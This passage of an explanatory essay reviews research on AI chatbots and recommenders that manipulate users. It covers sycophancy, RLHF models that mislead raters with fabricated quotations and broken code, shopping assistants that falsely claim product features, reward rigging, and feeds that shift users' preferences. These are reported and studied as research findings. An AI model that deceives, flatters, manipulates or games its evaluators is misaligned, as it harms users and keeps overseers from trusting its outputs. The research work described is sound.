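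That second problem exists in the first round of training, when a chatbot might leave out a risk by chance. It largely disappears by the last round, when the chatbot regularly leaves out risks for a particular kind of user. Carroll and colleagues want to use the idea of intent to tell accidents from systematic patterns, and a developer can often do that by counting how often the chatbot leaves out risks and for which users.

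They also describe a test for whether something is an agent: would it change its behaviour if its actions had different effects? If the simulated users started to reward frank warnings, the finished chatbot would still leave the warnings out because it no longer learns, but the training loop would adapt within a few rounds. So if anything here passes the test, it is the training loop, which includes a developer who decides to run it again.

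A model's written reasoning may not reveal its intent. Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its thoughts before replying to users with personal problems. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it wrote that it would deceive or manipulate users for their own benefit. However, the chatbot had learned this behaviour in training that involved no written reasoning, and earlier research had found that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Williams and colleagues compare the chatbot's justifications to motivated reasoning in people, who can justify almost anything they are already inclined to do.

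### Klenk's account of indifference

The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, says that someone acts manipulatively if they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there are for it. The manipulator doesn't have to want the person to make a mistake. A fraudster, for example, might be happy to use an honest method if it brought in as much money.

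Klenk first called this carelessness and later indifference. Klenk explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" suggested laziness, but many manipulators plan with great care. They are indifferent only to whether the other person comes to see the reasons.

Klenk's account doesn't require secrecy either, whereas Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary. They argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Klenk replies with an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father tells her all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear", knowing how guilty she will feel. She can see exactly what he is doing, but she cancels. He hasn't persuaded her that the trip is dangerous, and he hasn't coerced her, because she still had a choice.

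Klenk also objects to the implications of the view that manipulation must be hidden. On that view, a salesman's appeal to a car buyer's pride would stop being manipulation if the buyer saw through it, even though the salesman had done nothing different. The view also suggests that the public should learn to spot manipulation, when the better remedy is for manipulators to stop. Many people recognised the model's flattery in April 2025, but that did not make its behaviour any better.

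This original definition still refers to someone's aims. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, extends it to systems without intentions by considering the function of a means of influence. For example, the function of a video site's "watch next" suggestion may be to keep people watching. If its function doesn't include showing them reasons to watch, it influences them manipulatively, whatever its designers intended. Klenk gives the related case of software that runs A/B tests on a website and automatically adopts the winning design. The owner may want only more sales and never notice that the winning design tricks people into subscribing.

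A chatbot trained on thumbs up and thumbs down resembles that website. It gives the answers it does because similar answers got good ratings. To detect indifference, Klenk suggests comparing the actual influence with what it would have been if the aim had been to reveal reasons. The experiment with favourite colours comes close to such a comparison. A person's favourite colour has no bearing on whether they should gamble. If a chatbot warns people who prefer red against gambling and encourages people who prefer blue, or the reverse, the ratings can explain the difference, but the reasons for and against gambling can't.

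The account has two weaknesses. Klenk acknowledges that it may imply that all generative AI is manipulative, since a model that predicts text isn't built to reveal reasons to anyone. It also seems to imply that good answers are manipulative. Suppose users reward a chatbot for clear, complete advice about a mortgage, and training makes such advice more common. The chatbot then gives this advice because users liked it, which is also why it flatters them.

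The second problem has a reasonable solution. If users rewarded the mortgage advice because it showed them the relevant considerations, then the chatbot now gives that advice partly because it reveals reasons. Users' concern for reasons has some influence on the training when they can recognise a good reason, but none when they can't, as with an error they can't see. The same chatbot could then be manipulative about bookings but not about mortgages, which seems right.

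Klenk holds that an action either is or isn't manipulative, though it can be more or less wrong. This view is awkward to apply to mixed training. OpenAI's model learned from several signals, some of which rewarded correct and helpful answers, and the update changed the balance between them. It is more natural to say that the model became more indifferent to users' reasons than that it became manipulative on 24 April.

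Klenk also accepts that manipulation in this sense is sometimes permissible, as when parents get a small child into a coat without explaining the weather. Showing that a chatbot is indifferent therefore doesn't settle whether it has done wrong, and answering that still requires the five questions. But indifference is a better test than intention for these systems, because it directs attention to what produced an answer, which a developer can investigate. Although it makes no sense to blame a system without intentions, it can still manipulate people in this sense.

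### What the developer answers for

Blame must fall on people and depends on what they knew. A developer who trains a chatbot on thumbs ratings for the first time and finds that it flatters users has made a mistake. A developer who knows that these ratings reward flattery, and trains on them again without checking for it, is indifferent in Klenk's sense, even if everyone at the company means well. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whose view Carroll and colleagues cite, holds that people can manipulate without being aware that they intend to, and that pursuing an aim recklessly is enough.

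OpenAI's case in April 2025 fell between the two. It had discussed the risk, and some of its testers had noticed something off. It also reversed the update quickly and rightly accepted that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Users who clicked on answers they liked were not asking for a chatbot that would encourage a stranger's impulsive decision.

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, warns that such systems spread responsibility and can hide it without reducing it. Users supply the ratings, training produces the behaviour, and each employee sees only part of the process. But Williams and colleagues give a practical reason to hold the developer accountable. Targeted behaviour appears only with inputs like those used in training, so outsiders using public tests will probably miss it. The developer has the conversations and may be the only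 one able to check them.

Developers could look for manipulation by giving the chatbot pairs of users who differ only in some irrelevant trait and comparing the advice. They could also read what the chatbot says to the small groups whose ratings have risen most, since the average rating can hide changes in those groups. A developer that trains on thumbs up and thumbs down also needs a test that doesn't depend on them. After April, OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-release checks and said that it would block launches over such problems even when A/B tests looked good.

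Thumbs are still useful for finding problems. As OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs down usually means that something has gone wrong. A developer can investigate it without training on it. In an experiment by Han and colleagues that did train on approval, enough hearts could make up for a loss of helpfulness. They suggest a safer method that rewards hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness. This would prevent hearts from making up for a low helpfulness score, but the score would be only as accurate as the reward model that produced it.

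OpenAI also proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users come to regret something within weeks, such as a bad purchase. It wouldn't help a user who never discovers the mistake. Carroll and colleagues also note that a system rewarded over a longer period has more opportunities to influence people, possibly including what they want.

A developer could also go back to paid raters. A chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses, as it can with a user whose history it can access. It can still learn tactics that win approval from most raters, including ways of making a wrong answer look right.

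## A disputed experiment on models that mislead their evaluators

Paid raters often have too little time to check an answer properly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF made models' wrong answers more convincing to such raters without making the models more accurate. They presented the study in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2026, the conference's blog track published a re-examination by three researchers who had tried to build on the work and concluded that the original training was faulty. The disagreement is about what a developer lets the judge of an answer see.

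### Three minutes for a long story

In one task, a model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and writing an argument for its choice. Raters saw the argument and the full story and had three minutes to decide which option was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked. They could run their own tests.

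The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the stories, and ten computing students to judge the programs. Raters earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. For the programming problems, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

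| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, after RLHF | Change in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

RLHF barely changed the share of correct answers. With the specialised reward model, raters misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than they would have by guessing at random. They put at least as much effort into judging the trained models, using the full three minutes for both versions of the story model and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most raters made more mistakes after RLHF, although the result for programs is based on only ten people and is barely significant.

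One question was about redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which are free to read. Before RLHF, the model gave a vague argument for the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money. Afterwards, it defended the same answer with fabricated quotations full of figures. A rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The figures described gains to the British and American economies, so they wouldn't have shown that publishers gained anything even if the quotations had been real.

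The trained model's programs misled people differently. They were harder to read, so raters relied more on running tests. One faulty program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easier to spot.

### What "unintended" means

Wen and colleagues call this behaviour unintended, meaning only that the developers did not intend it, whether or not the model has intentions. Other researchers had already produced misleading models on purpose, by telling a model to deceive people, training it to write unsafe code when a trigger appeared, or using a reward designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues said that their rewards, training data and prompts were ordinary, with nothing in them to steer the model towards deception. If so, a developer following normal practice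 could produce a misleading model unintentionally.

The researchers also trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose, and these models' wrong answers misled people far less often than those of the models trained on the imperfect rewards. The researchers concluded that flaws in the usual rewards had taught the models to exploit human weaknesses. That is plausible, but the new reward did more than add information about what was true. It also ignored the arguments, so the models no longer gained anything by being persuasive. On the stories, the resulting arguments were generally unconvincing and left many raters unsure.

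### A judge without the story

The re-examination began as an attempt to extend the study. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the original training on the stories with the general reward model and got a similar result, with reward rising and accuracy falling somewhat. They then noticed that each trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, which was A in some runs and B in others.

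The likely explanation is in the code, which cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. The researchers had another AI model compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story, so it couldn't check whether a quotation was real, let alone whether the answer was right.

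Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper never mentions these limits. An appendix to that paper does omit the story from its list of the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

To repair the experiment, they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts, and changed the prompts. Accuracy now rose during training from 49%, about chance, to 72%. Reward hacking, which they define as the reward rising while accuracy falls, disappeared.

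They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but one of their own checks doesn't support this. When they withheld the story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but there was no reward hacking. Access to the story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, while the new model or the new prompts were enough to stop the hacking. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original complaint, which was that approval rose while accuracy didn't improve. It excludes a model that becomes more persuasive but remains no better than chance.

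The re-examination has other gaps. The researchers didn't repeat the tests with people, and they retrained only the story model with the general reward model. Each run needed eight specialised processors for about three days. They found that the code for the programming task also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers. This might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they didn't test it. The programming result is harder to dismiss than the story results because the reward for programs came from running them, which could detect some mistakes.

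The first author of the original study replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators work with limited information too. Judges in an earlier study of arguments about the same kind of stories hadn't seen the whole text either.

This fairly describes a rater who has three minutes to judge an answer about a text that takes fifteen minutes to read. But even a hurried rater can look up one quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The judges in the earlier study also had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations. The reply is even weaker for the model being trained, because a company that wanted a chatbot to answer questions about documents would normally let it read them.

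If the missing text was a mistake, nobody intended the misleading answers or the conditions that led to them. In that case, the study shows what an overlooked fault can produce, but it is much weaker evidence of how often careful training has this effect. The re-examination does not cast doubt on the finding about the raters, who had the story in front of them and still accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and that training on ordinary users' ratings has done so.

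### Who has to know the answer

A judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can reward only how plausible an answer looks. Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer equally often: right or wrong, with a plain or a persuasive argument. Suppose also that a judge without the story gives persuasive arguments 1 extra point. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues describe, with β at 1, persuasive answers rise from 50% to 73%, but half of all answers are still wrong. Answers that are both wrong and persuasive rise from 25% to 37%.

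If the judge has the story and also gives right answers 2 extra points, right answers rise to 88% and answers that are both wrong and persuasive fall to 9%. The model becomes just as persuasive as before, but mostly in defence of right answers. So by choosing what the judge sees, the designer determines whether a model learns persuasion along with accuracy or instead of it.

The second result also requires the model to be able to identify the right answer, which it usually couldn't do in the original experiment on stories. Chandna and colleagues gave the story to both the model and its judge, so their repair can't show whether giving it to only one of them would have been enough.

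*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants that could see a product's features while the customer saw only its price. During training, another language model played the customer and gave feedback before finding out whether the product was suitable. When the assistant had information that a product lacked a feature, it claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

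Knowing the truth therefore didn't keep the assistant honest when its judge couldn't check its claims. The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" by asking it multiple-choice questions about the features. After training, its claims depended much less on those beliefs, which suggests that training had mostly changed what it reported rather than what it could work out. The researchers call this bullshit, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for its truth. Klenk's account of manipulation as indifference is similar, but it concerns indifference to whether people see the reasons for something rather than to truth.

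After training, paltering (misleading people with true statements) was the most harmful of the four habits the researchers measured. For example, an assistant might say that a fund has had strong returns and leave out the risks. Paltering was associated with a loss to the customer of 0.49 points before training and 0.89 afterwards, on a scale where buying an unsuitable product counts as a loss of 1 point.

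Making raters more suspicious is not a complete solution either. Lang and colleagues consider a system trained to look as good as possible to a person who sees only part of its work. They prove that if such a system isn't actually the best one, then compared with the best it leads the person to overestimate it more, sacrifices real performance to avoid being underestimated, or both. They compare the second fault to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next. In one of their software examples, a suspicious user teaches the assistant to fill the log with detail that nobody wants.

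### Asking after the consequences

A developer could show raters what happens to someone who follows an answer, instead of giving them more information about the answer itself. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their shopping task, a simulated customer asks for a television with a certain resolution, talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. Ordinary training collects feedback at that point. The new method first simulates the outcome, such as the customer discovering that the television has the wrong resolution, and then collects feedback. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the assistant described the product, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

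The researchers then tested the finished assistants with 200 people, who each had a requirement to meet and could ask about the products' features and prices. Each person rated the assistant after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
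| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of people who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1. A company that collected only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between an assistant that helped people and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

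These results come from real people, but the feedback used in training came from a language model playing the customer. The researchers trained assistants only to give advice about shopping, restaurants and courses, where each option had a short list of features and the customer had a clear requirement. In general tests for made-up facts, sycophancy and breaches of privacy, an assistant trained with hindsight on shopping alone also did better than one trained on immediate feedback. But it is much harder to simulate what will happen to a woman who takes a chatbot's advice about her brother, so the method may be difficult to use for such conversations.

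The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. When the researchers used a smaller, less accurate model to simulate outcomes, customers in the simulation still did far better than with immediate feedback. An inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no incentive to deceive anyone, but the assistant can still learn the simulation's mistakes. If the simulator had access to only a tenth of a story, its prediction of a wrong answer's consequences would be little better than a guess.

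Hindsight can also miss harm from things people didn't do. In the test with real people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't have known whether the assistant had talked them out of a good purchase. The chatbot that learned to discourage users from making bookings might have done well under the same arrangement. A developer would also need to show people what they had missed.

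### Bad reasons that convince

The answer about open-access journals is a hard case for the test of respect for reasoning, because it gave the rater reasons and didn't appeal to fear, pride or habit. The rater considered the evidence and drew a conclusion, which looks like rational persuasion rather than manipulation.

But an argument can engage someone's reasoning and still undermine it. The rater shown invented quotations reasoned from false premises, as did the user in the case of the hidden error message. This is deception, and checking the quotations would expose it. Wen and colleagues also found arguments that selectively quoted real passages from the story, and checking those quotations would only make the arguments look better. Other arguments contained subtle mistakes about cause and effect, so the rater might have had every relevant fact and still reasoned badly.

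A bad argument isn't manipulative merely because it convinces someone. A student who misreads the story and sincerely gives a poor reason for the wrong answer has made a mistake, and the rater can learn something by working out why. It matters whether the argument would have been the same if the answer had been right. In the rerun of the original training, the models chose the same letter for almost every question and then argued for it, so the arguments can't have been the reason for the choice. A rater who took them as evidence was misled in the same way as the woman whose chatbot would have agreed with her brother too.

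Lawyers also argue for whichever side they are given, and few people call that manipulation in itself. The jury knows which side each lawyer is on and hears from both. Wen and colleagues' raters knew that an answer might be wrong, but not that training had favoured convincing arguments whether or not the story supported them. Nobody argued for the other option, either. A developer could test for this kind of indifference by having the model defend each option in turn. If raters find both arguments equally convincing, neither should count as evidence, and the developer shouldn't train on the resulting judgments.

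The answers to the other questions also mostly count against the persuasive wrong answer. Raters could have resisted it by searching the story for the quotation, but they had only three minutes and had to choose what to check. The faulty programs were harder to resist because they passed the sensible tests that careful raters wrote. The researchers could correct the raters' mistakes because they had an answer key. Developers usually have no answer key for the work that most needs human judgment, and Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few answers themselves can also be fooled.

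The persuasive answer did not serve anyone's goals either. It raised the model's score but cost the rater money, because raters earned $3 for a correct judgment about a story and $1.50 for a wrong one. The developer would have paid for training that made the model harder to check and no more accurate.

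## Systems that can change what a person wants

A rater who believed an invented quotation still wanted to judge the answer correctly, and would have changed the verdict after checking the story. But when a system changes what a person wants, the person may see nothing to correct. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. (This Alice, and Bob below, are not the raters in the scheduling example.) She tells the assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore these instructions and order fast food.

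It would be hard to say which request the assistant should follow even if Alice had changed her mind on her own. But suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raised that satisfaction more than urging her to eat well. The assistant soothes her, she stops worrying, and she eats fast food without guilt. Alice is now truly satisfied and approves of what the assistant did, although it would have horrified her when she made her first request.

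### A reward function that can change

Most training methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead give the person a different reward function for each "cognitive state", by which they mean anything internal that affects the person's judgments, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

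- the states that the world can be in
- the cognitive states that the person can be in, each written as θ
- the actions that the system can take
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

The standard model has a single reward function, so the system's actions can change only the world. The systems in this section can also change what the person wants, and the person may then score the same action differently.

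This makes no difference if one course of action is best by the standards of every version of the person that could result. If no course of action meets that test, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous, and the developer has to decide which version's standards to use.

Bob's case is ambiguous in this way. At each step, his feed can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. The table gives his scores for each action.

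| | Feed does nothing | Feed shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

With his original views, Bob wouldn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he came to believe them, but if he did become a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see them even if he later stopped believing them.

Suppose the developer trains the feed to maximise Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at the time. Over H steps, doing nothing scores 10 × H points. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, for a total of −100 + 100 × (H − 1). Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, 20 to 0. Over three steps, influencing him scores higher, 100 to 30, and over ten steps the gap grows to 800 to 100. Influencing him is the best policy by this measure whenever there are more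 than two steps.

Even if the scores are right, their sum shows that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if a point means the same to both versions of him, which philosophers and economists dispute. Bob also cannot protect himself by objecting more strongly. If he scored the first influence at −1,000 because he knew that many steps would follow, his conspiracy-theorist self could raise his own scores in reply, and the contest would never end.

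### How far ahead the system plans

Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing how a person changes with how they would have changed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it makes the person change differently from that baseline. This definition includes side effects, so a system can have such an incentive without having anything like an aim to change people.

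Compared with doing nothing, the feed loses 110 points in the first step by influencing Bob and gains 90 in each later step, so its total is higher from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two reward functions in which the person can't change back. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that maximises the person's satisfaction at the time will have an incentive to influence them once it plans far enough ahead.

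Training systems to look only one step ahead rules out influence that takes many steps, and it removes the incentive in Bob's case. But it can also hide the later harms of influence. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the feed less later. A system that counts only the next click will choose the headline, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. No horizon is safe for every kind of influence, and a system that recommends many kinds of content may face several kinds at once.

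### Judging by what the person wanted at first

A developer could instead score everything by the person's initial reward function. Bob's initial function gives conspiracy theories −100 at every step, however much he might come to enjoy them, so the feed would not steer him toward them. Alice's assistant would keep refusing to order fast food.

But this objective protects whatever the person wants when the developer asks. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest by chance, the feed would draw him back in, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns when he might have begun to question them. Asking people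 again from time to time may not help, because a person the system has kept in the same state can sincerely give the same answer.

Judging an AI system by what a person initially wants doesn't remove its incentive to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it and score his life at −10 at every step. By his initial standards, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there, which changes what he wants as a by-product of giving him what he used to want.

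### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each would do to Bob if he starts with his original views.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Result for Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | Bob's at each step | Influences him over more than two steps | Favours turning people into someone easier to satisfy |
| **Final reward** | Bob's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Influences him, even in one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
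| **Initial reward** | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in bad wants and makes Derek miserable |
| **Natural shifts reward** | Bob's as it would have developed without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve their wants, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | Bob's at each step, but the system may not alter how his wants develop | Leaves him alone | Often allows nothing except doing nothing |
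| **Myopic reward** | Bob's now, about the next step only | Leaves him alone | Makes the system less capable, and still chooses misleading headlines |
| **Privileged reward** | One version of Bob's, which the designer picks | Depends on the version | Someone has to pick, and pursuing the chosen wants can still change them |
| **ParetoUD** | That of every version of Bob who could come about | Leaves him alone | Lets any one version veto an improvement |

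Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time reward. Ordinary RLHF for chatbots resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because raters judge an answer after it has already affected them. If a whole reply counts as one step, RLHF looks more like myopic reward. These comparisons are loose, and Carroll and colleagues need several simplifying assumptions to make them.

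Final reward creates the strongest incentive to influence Bob. If the feed influences him once and asks him afterwards, he scores that step at 100, whereas he would have scored doing nothing at 10. The objection he would have made beforehand doesn't count.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that every version of the person that could arise rates the system's behaviour at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the developer chooses one that nobody could improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The system can still influence the person, but only in ways to which no version objects. Bob, with his original views, would rate being shown conspiracy theories as worse than doing nothing, so the feed doesn't act.

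Versions of the person who may never exist also have a veto. If a tutor could in principle turn a student into someone who despises learning, that version's judgment counts against teaching, even if the tutor would never do so. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing may often be the only policy that avoids a veto, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

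### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which will make her energetic, or do nothing, which will leave her tired. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energetic, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. In that state, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

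Diana's scores and the effects of the actions are the same as in Bob's case, but many people who would object to Bob's feed would welcome Diana's trainer. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no objective calculated only from the scores and the effects of actions can treat the two cases differently. If nudging Diana is right and influencing Bob is wrong, every such objective gives the wrong result in one of the two cases.

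The model treats both Diana's case and Bob's as changes of cognitive state, so anyone who sees a difference between them has to find it in something the model omits. The obvious candidates are how the influence works and what it does to the person's ability to judge. Exercise lets Diana find out how she feels afterwards, which is a good reason for wanting to exercise. The conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, and he scores them highly because of those beliefs. Some people would say that the trainer should leave Diana alone anyway, since she is an adult who has said no.

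Developers might be able to add this information to the model, for example by scoring everything as Bob would if his beliefs were accurate. Carroll and colleagues find this reasonable in principle but doubt that developers can reliably separate beliefs from preferences in practice. This approach would also leave some cases unsettled. The assistant could have soothed Alice by deceiving her into thinking fast food is harmless, but it could also have helped her accept a shorter life with more pleasure in it, without necessarily telling her anything false.

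### When asking can't steer the answer

A system may be able to influence what it learns by choosing what to ask, even before it changes anyone. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when this is possible for a system that learns its reward function while pursuing it. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's gives 1. Whether the child can influence the answer by choosing which parent to ask depends on what each parent would say.

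| What the child knows about the parents | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Can the child steer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | No |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Not on average, but the choice of parent can matter |
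| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Yes |

When the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the world, and asking either parent only reveals it. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process uninfluenceable. Formally, the probability of each reward function must depend only on what the environment is like, so the system's actions can give it evidence about the environment but can't change which reward function is correct.

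A weaker condition is that a process be unriggable, meaning that the system's actions can't change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. If each parent answers independently, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the career, so no earlier fact settles what the child should be.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead to bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system plays White or Black at chess, and the system earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for White and Black, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of being the one it ends up with, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so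 the best policy is to swap the reward functions and lose.

A riggable process can make a system act against every goal it might have. In the case where the parents disagree, Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 point for asking the mother, which makes asking her worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. The child still asks her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 point available after asking the father.

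The system may also avoid asking. Armstrong and colleagues trained a simple program on a small grid with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a parent in each of two more. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". Until the program asked, it gave each of the two careers half the weight, so going straight for the money was worth 0.5 × 10, less 0.1 for the move, or 4.9. Asking would have been worth less than 1. The program learned to take the money without asking, which would have scored −0.1 under either parent's answer. A coding assistant that scored its work by its own current estimate of the user's wishes might never ask whether the user wanted thorough tests.

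Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their remedy with an envelope. If a system's task is to satisfy the reward function that someone wrote down and sealed in the envelope an hour ago, the system can't affect what was written. If someone will write the reward function an hour from now, the system can write it itself. The reward function becomes uninfluenceable again if the task is to satisfy what the person would have written if nobody had turned the system on.

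When people's wants change, this remedy leads back to two of the eight objectives. An envelope from an hour ago contains Bob's initial wants, and using it risks lock-in. An envelope from a world without the system contains the wants he would have developed naturally. Neither stops the system from changing Bob in the meantime, as Derek's case shows. The remedy also limits correction. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a developer who wants to prevent steering has to fix much of the process in advance. The condition also assumes that an answer already exists, which may not be true of a preference that people construct while answering.

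### A simulated feed

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes how recommender systems could change what people want. A platform designs its recommendations to get clicks, purchases or time on the site. What people do affects what they like, which affects what they do next, so recommendations that at first match a person's tastes can end up changing them.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes could shift in response to a recommender. The users started with similar tastes, chose from the items on offer, and gradually adopted tastes that were more convenient given what they expected the feed to show them. Some tastes made users' choices more predictable, and so made the users easier to satisfy. The researchers compared a recommender that planned only for the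 next choice with one that planned for the long term. They also trained a long-term version whose score depended partly on how much users would have liked its recommendations with their initial tastes, and with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement, by users' tastes at the time | By their initial tastes | By their tastes under random recommendations |
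|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by about 31%, which a company measuring only engagement would have counted as a success. But the recommendations had become worthless by the standards users started with. The long-term recommender had made nearly everyone's tastes converge, and the short-term one had done so to a lesser degree.

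The extra terms largely prevented this, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the ordinary long-term recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company might disagree. Engagement was only 8% lower than with the short-term recommender.

A real platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the value of the harmful long-term recommender. Measured by users' initial tastes, that value was −0.08, but the model predicted 1.28.

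The simulation shows that ordinary training can produce a system that exploits an incentive to change users' tastes, but the researchers built that incentive in by choosing which tastes would be easy to satisfy and how users would adapt. They say that real users may behave differently. Random recommendations also changed users' tastes, so they aren't neutral. In 2022, the researchers wrote that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

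The 2025 experiment with a sycophantic chatbot changed people's beliefs and intentions about one quarrel. It doesn't show that months of such conversations would change what people want from their relationships. Testing that would take a much longer study.

### Approval after the change

Alice now approves of what her assistant did. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, that people should be better off "as judged by themselves", the assistant seems to have made her better off.

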